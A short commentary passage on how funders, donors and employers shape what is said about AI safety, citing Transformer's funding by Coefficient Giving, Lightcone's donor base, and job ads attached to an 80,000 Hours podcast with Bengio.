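Funders may not gain much influence over what the people they fund say. Coefficient Giving provides most of Transformer's money, yet Transformer published a long criticism of AI safety's insularity and its close ties to effective altruism. This is a good sign for the publication's independence, though readers can't know which articles its editors decided against. Writers and podcasters who earn their own money can also risk annoying a funder. Lightcone now relies on many private donors instead of a few large institutions, but those donors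 can also stop giving.

AI companies have lost some control over their public image, since one departing employee can now reach more people than a company blog. But companies, grantmakers and non-profits still have the jobs, and they advertise them wherever they can reach suitable candidates. When 80,000 Hours posted its podcast interview with Bengio on the EA Forum, it mentioned in the notes that LawZero and Coefficient Giving were both hiring.
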